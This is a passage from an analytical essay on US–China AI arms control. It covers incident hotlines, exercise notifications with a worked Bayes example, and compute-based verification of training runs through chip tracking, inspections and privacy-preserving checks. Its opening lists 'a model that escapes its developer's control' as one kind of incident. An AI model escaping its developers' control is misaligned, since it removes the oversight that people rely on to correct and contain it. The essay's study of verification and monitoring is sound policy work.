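Neither announcement defines an incident. It might be a drone that strays across a border, a model that escapes its developer's control or a cyberattack by criminals using a commercial system. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two militaries have a separate working group on crisis communication, which met in Washington on 2–3 November, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026).

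Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen that month. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That commitment would go well beyond the 2024 statement, but Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement from the talks contained it. Without a text, the two sides can't compare their understandings of what they promised or check compliance.

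Some scholars think regular meetings matter more than the wording. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue based partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They think such talks last when they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* similarly recommends regular exchanges between technical experts instead of negotiations, leaving limits until some trust has returned. But China cancelled the maritime talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

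### How a notification works

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official who also contributed to the Brookings exchange, proposes that the United States and China notify each other of AI-enabled exercises and share the safety lessons afterwards. Suppose state A tells state B, two weeks ahead, that 200 unarmed drones will fly over a stretch of sea for three days. A says the drones will navigate autonomously under human supervision, and gives a telephone number. B can use radar to check the dates, the area and the approximate number of drones. If a drone heads towards B's coast, B's officers will know that it may have strayed by accident, and can call A before deciding whether to shoot.

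A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could help. Suppose B's analysts initially see a 10% chance that a launch on this scale is the start of an attack, and a 90% chance that it is an exercise. Suppose also that A announces 95% of its exercises, and would send a false announcement before half of its attacks. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an attack after a notice is

P(attack | notice) = (0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.055

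The notice cuts the estimate from 10% to about 5.5%. If the drones appear without one, the same calculation gives

P(attack | no notice) = (0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.53

Once notices are routine, an exercise without one is alarming, so a clerk who forgets to send a notice could cause a crisis. If A would also announce 95% of its attacks as exercises, B learns nothing from the notice and its estimate stays at 10%. Real analysts do not know these probabilities, as Nelson would point out, but they only need to believe that an attacker is less likely than a government holding an exercise to send a notice.

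Even if the notice is honest, B cannot tell from radar whether the drones were autonomous or remotely piloted, whether the supervisors could have stopped them, or whether the same software could select targets the following week. Kahl calls this a "double-distinguishability problem" because military and civilian networks may also contain the same AI software. To limit the risk of spying, he suggests exchanging testing principles and procedural documents, but not code.

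### Whether unverified promises are worth having

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Paul Scharre made the general case for confidence-building measures in *AI and International Stability* (2021). They were concerned with accidents and unintended escalation, which rivals share an interest in avoiding. One of their models was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for American and Soviet warships on signalling and keeping a safe distance. Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Other navies could see whether a ship was complying, and captains have little to gain from a collision.

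Perry World House adds that the obstacles to agreements on AI and nuclear weapons are real but "frequently overstated". It argues that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement would have years to take effect, and that some testing standards are already public because of AI's commercial origins. The first point is persuasive and close to Montgomery's argument about diffusion. Public standards are less helpful, because an armed force may follow them in its published policy but depart from them in a classified system.

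An obvious objection to unverified promises is that they constrain only governments that already mean to keep them. In early 2022, Russia described some of its troop movements near Ukraine as exercises. That February, Ukraine used the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, to ask Russia to explain them. Russia did not answer, and it invaded less than two weeks later. Ukraine learned something from the refusal, but the procedure did not restrain Russia.

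Lonergan accepts much of this. She writes that the new US–China arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement, would not slow either country's AI development, and therefore do not amount to arms control. She thinks it is more useful to judge them by whether they make the rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. By that standard, an incident channel could be useful even if neither side limits the weapons it builds.

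Voluntary measures are thus most useful where a mistake would hurt both sides, as with a stray drone or a false warning, and least useful where one side gains by cheating, which is where Jervis's objection also applies. A pledge of human control falls between these cases, because neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war, but either might shorten human review if it thought speed would win a battle.

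The Cold War superpowers used both kinds of measure. In early 1963, as Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*, the number of on-site inspections allowed each year summed up the gap between the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban. The two sides never agreed on that number. That June they set up the Moscow–Washington hotline, which required no inspections. In August they signed a narrower ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could monitor from outside the other's territory. The hotline gave the two leaders a way to talk in later crises, but it limited no weapons, and the Soviet nuclear stockpile grew roughly tenfold by 1986.

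## Whether monitoring chips and computation can restore verification

Hotlines and shared principles do not solve the counting problem. The most direct answer, proposed by some researchers, is to count chips instead of models. Copies of a model are easy to make and hide, but the chips that train a leading model are physical goods, and a developer needs tens of thousands of them at once. Governments could set rules for large computations and check compliance by monitoring chips, data centres and the work the chips do. This is called compute-based verification, where "compute" means the chips and processing that train or run AI models. Nelson does not appear to have proposed such a scheme or debated its proponents.

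Suppose a treaty covers every training run of 10²⁶ operations or more, a size that the largest runs have probably passed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A chip like Nvidia's H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second but spends much of its time waiting for data, so assume that it achieves 40% of that. In 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, one chip does

0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations

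and the whole run needs

10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000 chips

Based on figures in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), those chips would draw about 32 megawatts, and the cooling equipment would be large enough to show up in satellite images. Like a missile base, such a site is hard to move and fairly hard to hide.

### The nuclear comparison

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, compared this idea with three kinds of nuclear agreement: non-proliferation treaties, American–Soviet (later Russian) arms limits, and test bans. For each kind, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure, though some weaker, earlier systems did fail.

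The worst failures of nuclear inspections involved undeclared sites. Under the standard safeguards agreements of the 1970s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked the nuclear material that each government reported. Baker found no case of a government trying to divert a significant quantity from an inspected facility. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities, and the inspectors missed them. Part of Iraq's programme was in buildings next to the declared ones. After Iraq's programme was discovered in 1991, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more power to look for hidden sites. The protocol has hardly been tested, since Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while under it.

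Baker concluded that verifying rules on large training runs could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments prepared for it. They would need affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and an initial, incomplete monitoring system that they could extend quickly once they had the political will. Washington and Moscow similarly inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

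Neither preparation is far along. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the European Union, the United States and Britain have relied on companies to report their own computing totals and have had no independent technical way to check them. Baker also conceded that governments would probably accept less cost and intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI worried them less.

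### The steps of a scheme

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how a scheme might work. Owners of large clusters declare which chips they have and where, and users declare what they ran on them. Inspectors have to establish that each declared computation happened as described and followed the rules. They also have to rule out undeclared work on the declared chips, and large clusters missing from the declarations. The scheme is about as reliable as the weakest of these four checks, because a cheat needs only one gap.

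New chips are the easiest to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, produces. A registry could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. Customs officers can stop a crate of chips, but not the emailed design files that worry Nelson.

Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It has identified the facilities that hold only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten think that more tracing would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That is about 30 times as many as the example requires, although they presumably belong to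 many owners.

At declared sites, inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. MIRI, a research institute that favours halting frontier AI development, compares this to inspections under the START nuclear treaty in its *Summary* (2026). In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart judged that joint monitoring of everything physical entering or leaving a data centre was feasible within two years.

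Confirming what the chips did is the hardest step. In one method, the developer saves snapshots of a model at intervals during training, with a record of the data used in between. Inspectors pick an interval at random, so the developer cannot know in advance which one they will check, as with New START's warhead counts. They then repeat the computation from the earlier snapshot. If they arrive at the later one, that part of the declaration was true. But optimised training software does not always produce exactly the same numbers twice. *OVIG* (2026) notes that forcing exact repetition can raise costs or alter the training process, and proposes a method that tolerates small differences. Inspectors would also need other evidence, such as power readings, to show that the chips were not also doing undeclared work.

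| Step | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring chips and large runs | Some national rules, including EU duties for models above 10²⁵ operations | An international duty to declare |
| Tracking chips | Export controls and trade data | A registry of individual chips |
| Inspecting declared sites | Methods from nuclear treaties | Permission to enter |
| Finding undeclared sites | Satellite images, fairly reliable for large sites | A dependable way to find small or well-hidden ones |
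| Confirming what chips did | Software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy when operators cooperated | Tests against operators who cheat, meters built into chips, and proofs of training that work at full scale |

Ansari rates 20 such mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Meters on chips, for example, might take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to become common. Ansari argues that the meters don't have to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find, because even a government could not secretly alter thousands of chips one by one. A flaw inserted at the factory is a more serious danger because it would affect every chip. Each government would also have to trust reports from chips that its rival may have designed.

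Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff could begin much sooner. Baker and colleagues treat them as separate layers of verification but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Governments must also be willing to act on what they learn. AMC Insights (2026), published by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, observes that states tend not to demand special inspections when a great power protects the suspect. It proposes that unusual computing activity automatically trigger an inspection.

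### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), guesses that the amount needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, a worrying capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in a year. A 90-day training run would then need about 3,200 chips instead of 32,000, and about 320 a year after that.

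Satellites can find most data centres with the equivalent of 10,000 or more H100s if nobody has tried to hide them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on hospitals and hotels, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. At Ho's central rate of efficiency gain, the example run would need fewer than 10,000 chips after about six months, with a range from less than four months to 20. The 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source analysis, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But even without any gain in efficiency, a patient cheat could do the original run on 10,000 chips in about 290 days.

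The yearly rate may exaggerate what a cheat with a small cluster would gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as training runs get larger. However, Ho notes that the paper's estimates extrapolate from small experiments to runs about 100,000 times larger. Ho also thinks better training data explains much of the progress.

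Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then have to monitor more and smaller sites. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) also proposes restricting research that makes training more efficient, and suggests interviewing researchers regularly to check compliance. This would extend verification from hardware to ideas, which are at least as hard to track as software. The computation used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would soon cover many ordinary commercial models too.

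Baker and colleagues doubt that any scheme could hold back a particular capability forever. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. This aim is more modest and more realistic than a permanent cap.

### Verifying development and verifying use

Much military AI would fall outside a limit on large training runs. The scheme Baker and colleagues describe covers work on thousands of chips over several months, and they acknowledge that much smaller systems may be enough for narrow military purposes. A model that recognises tanks in drone footage is a likely example.

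Models that already exist are also a problem. Barnett points out that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A government that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove that no copies remained.

Developers can also adapt a model after inspectors have approved it. Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, usually takes less than 1% of the original computation, according to Ansari. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, 1% is 10²⁴ operations, which 320 chips could perform in 90 days. An army could take an approved civilian model and fine-tune it on targeting data at a site too small for satellites to identify. The army might not even need to adapt the model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* predicts that leading commercial models will enter military tools through partnerships between defence contractors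 and AI companies.

Compute-based verification can reveal much more about how a model was developed than about how a weapon uses it. Evidence about development, such as the amount of computation, the training data and the test results, is mostly in data centres. Whether a weapon selects its own targets, or gives an officer time to overrule it, depends on the weapon's software and its operators' orders. Chip monitoring reveals little about either, so the difficulty Nelson identifies persists most clearly here.

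One of Baker's hypothetical rules would require large models in autonomous weapons to be trained to be harder to fool. Inspectors might confirm from the training records that a certain model complied, but they would still have to establish that the weapon carried that model and that no one later replaced it.

Some military uses need large data centres, such as analysing intelligence from thousands of sensors. A scheme that covers large-scale deployment could in principle apply there, but Barnett warns that states may refuse to open military data centres to inspectors. A rival would then have to guess how many chips were inside.

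### Whether more assurance exposes more secrets

Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, argued in War on the Rocks in August 2026 that solving one verification problem can make another worse. His example is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor training runs above a threshold but not limit them, so that each would get warning of what the other was building. This is close to what Nelson calls uncertainty management, although Daley does not mention her.

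To check a declaration, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also show how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do secret work and how a laboratory organises its research. The inspected government therefore restricts the data, which leaves its rival less certain that the declaration is accurate. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more access and increases the fear of spying. Better AI analysis adds to that fear because it can extract more secrets from the same records, even years after they were collected.

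Nuclear history supports only part of this argument. Fear of espionage contributed to the 1963 deadlock over test-ban inspections. But seismology improved, and an international network of sensors has since detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests from outside the country. In that case, better monitoring did not require more intrusion. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has still not entered into force, which fits Daley's other point that governments decide politically how much doubt they will tolerate.

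Nuclear inspectors have also worked inside sensitive sites for decades. Baker cites an IAEA report that found no substantiated case of anyone leaking safeguards information since 1970. But to confirm a training run, inspectors might need the model, its data and its code, which are the secrets at stake. Daley's argument therefore applies most strongly to checks on what chips did, and much less to counting them. It also complicates Nelson's case for agreements that keep information flowing, since a government may lose secrets by supplying that information.

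The main reply is that inspectors could receive the result of a check without seeing the data behind it. With a technique called Confidential Computing, each side sends encrypted data to a chip that will run only a program both have examined. The chip then releases a short answer, such as pass or fail. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. However, Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable, and Ansari reported in April 2026 that they did not yet support work spread across many AI chips, such as a large training run.

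Other designs avoid relying on the AI chips. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting taps on every data cable that enters or leaves a data centre. The taps would record a short digital fingerprint of the traffic. An auditor could later demand the data behind any fingerprint, and the operator would send that data to a secure facility, which would check it without revealing it. The researchers estimate that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months. Under a related proposal in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), each side would repeat declared work on computers it trusts, and the results would then be compared.

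Sensors may reveal less than either method. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an Nvidia H200 to test whether the electric current a chip draws matches its declared work. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would protect secrets best, but *OVIG* describes current systems as too costly and difficult for routine training of large models.

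These methods could narrow the trade-off, but none is ready for a treaty between rivals. Daley notes that recent work on limiting disclosure covers only six narrowly defined tasks, far fewer than a whole regime would have to cover against a hostile state. He wants governments, laboratories and chip makers to test systems together before negotiating positions become fixed, and to measure what each system discloses as well as what it detects. Scientists took two decades to do this work for the nuclear test ban.
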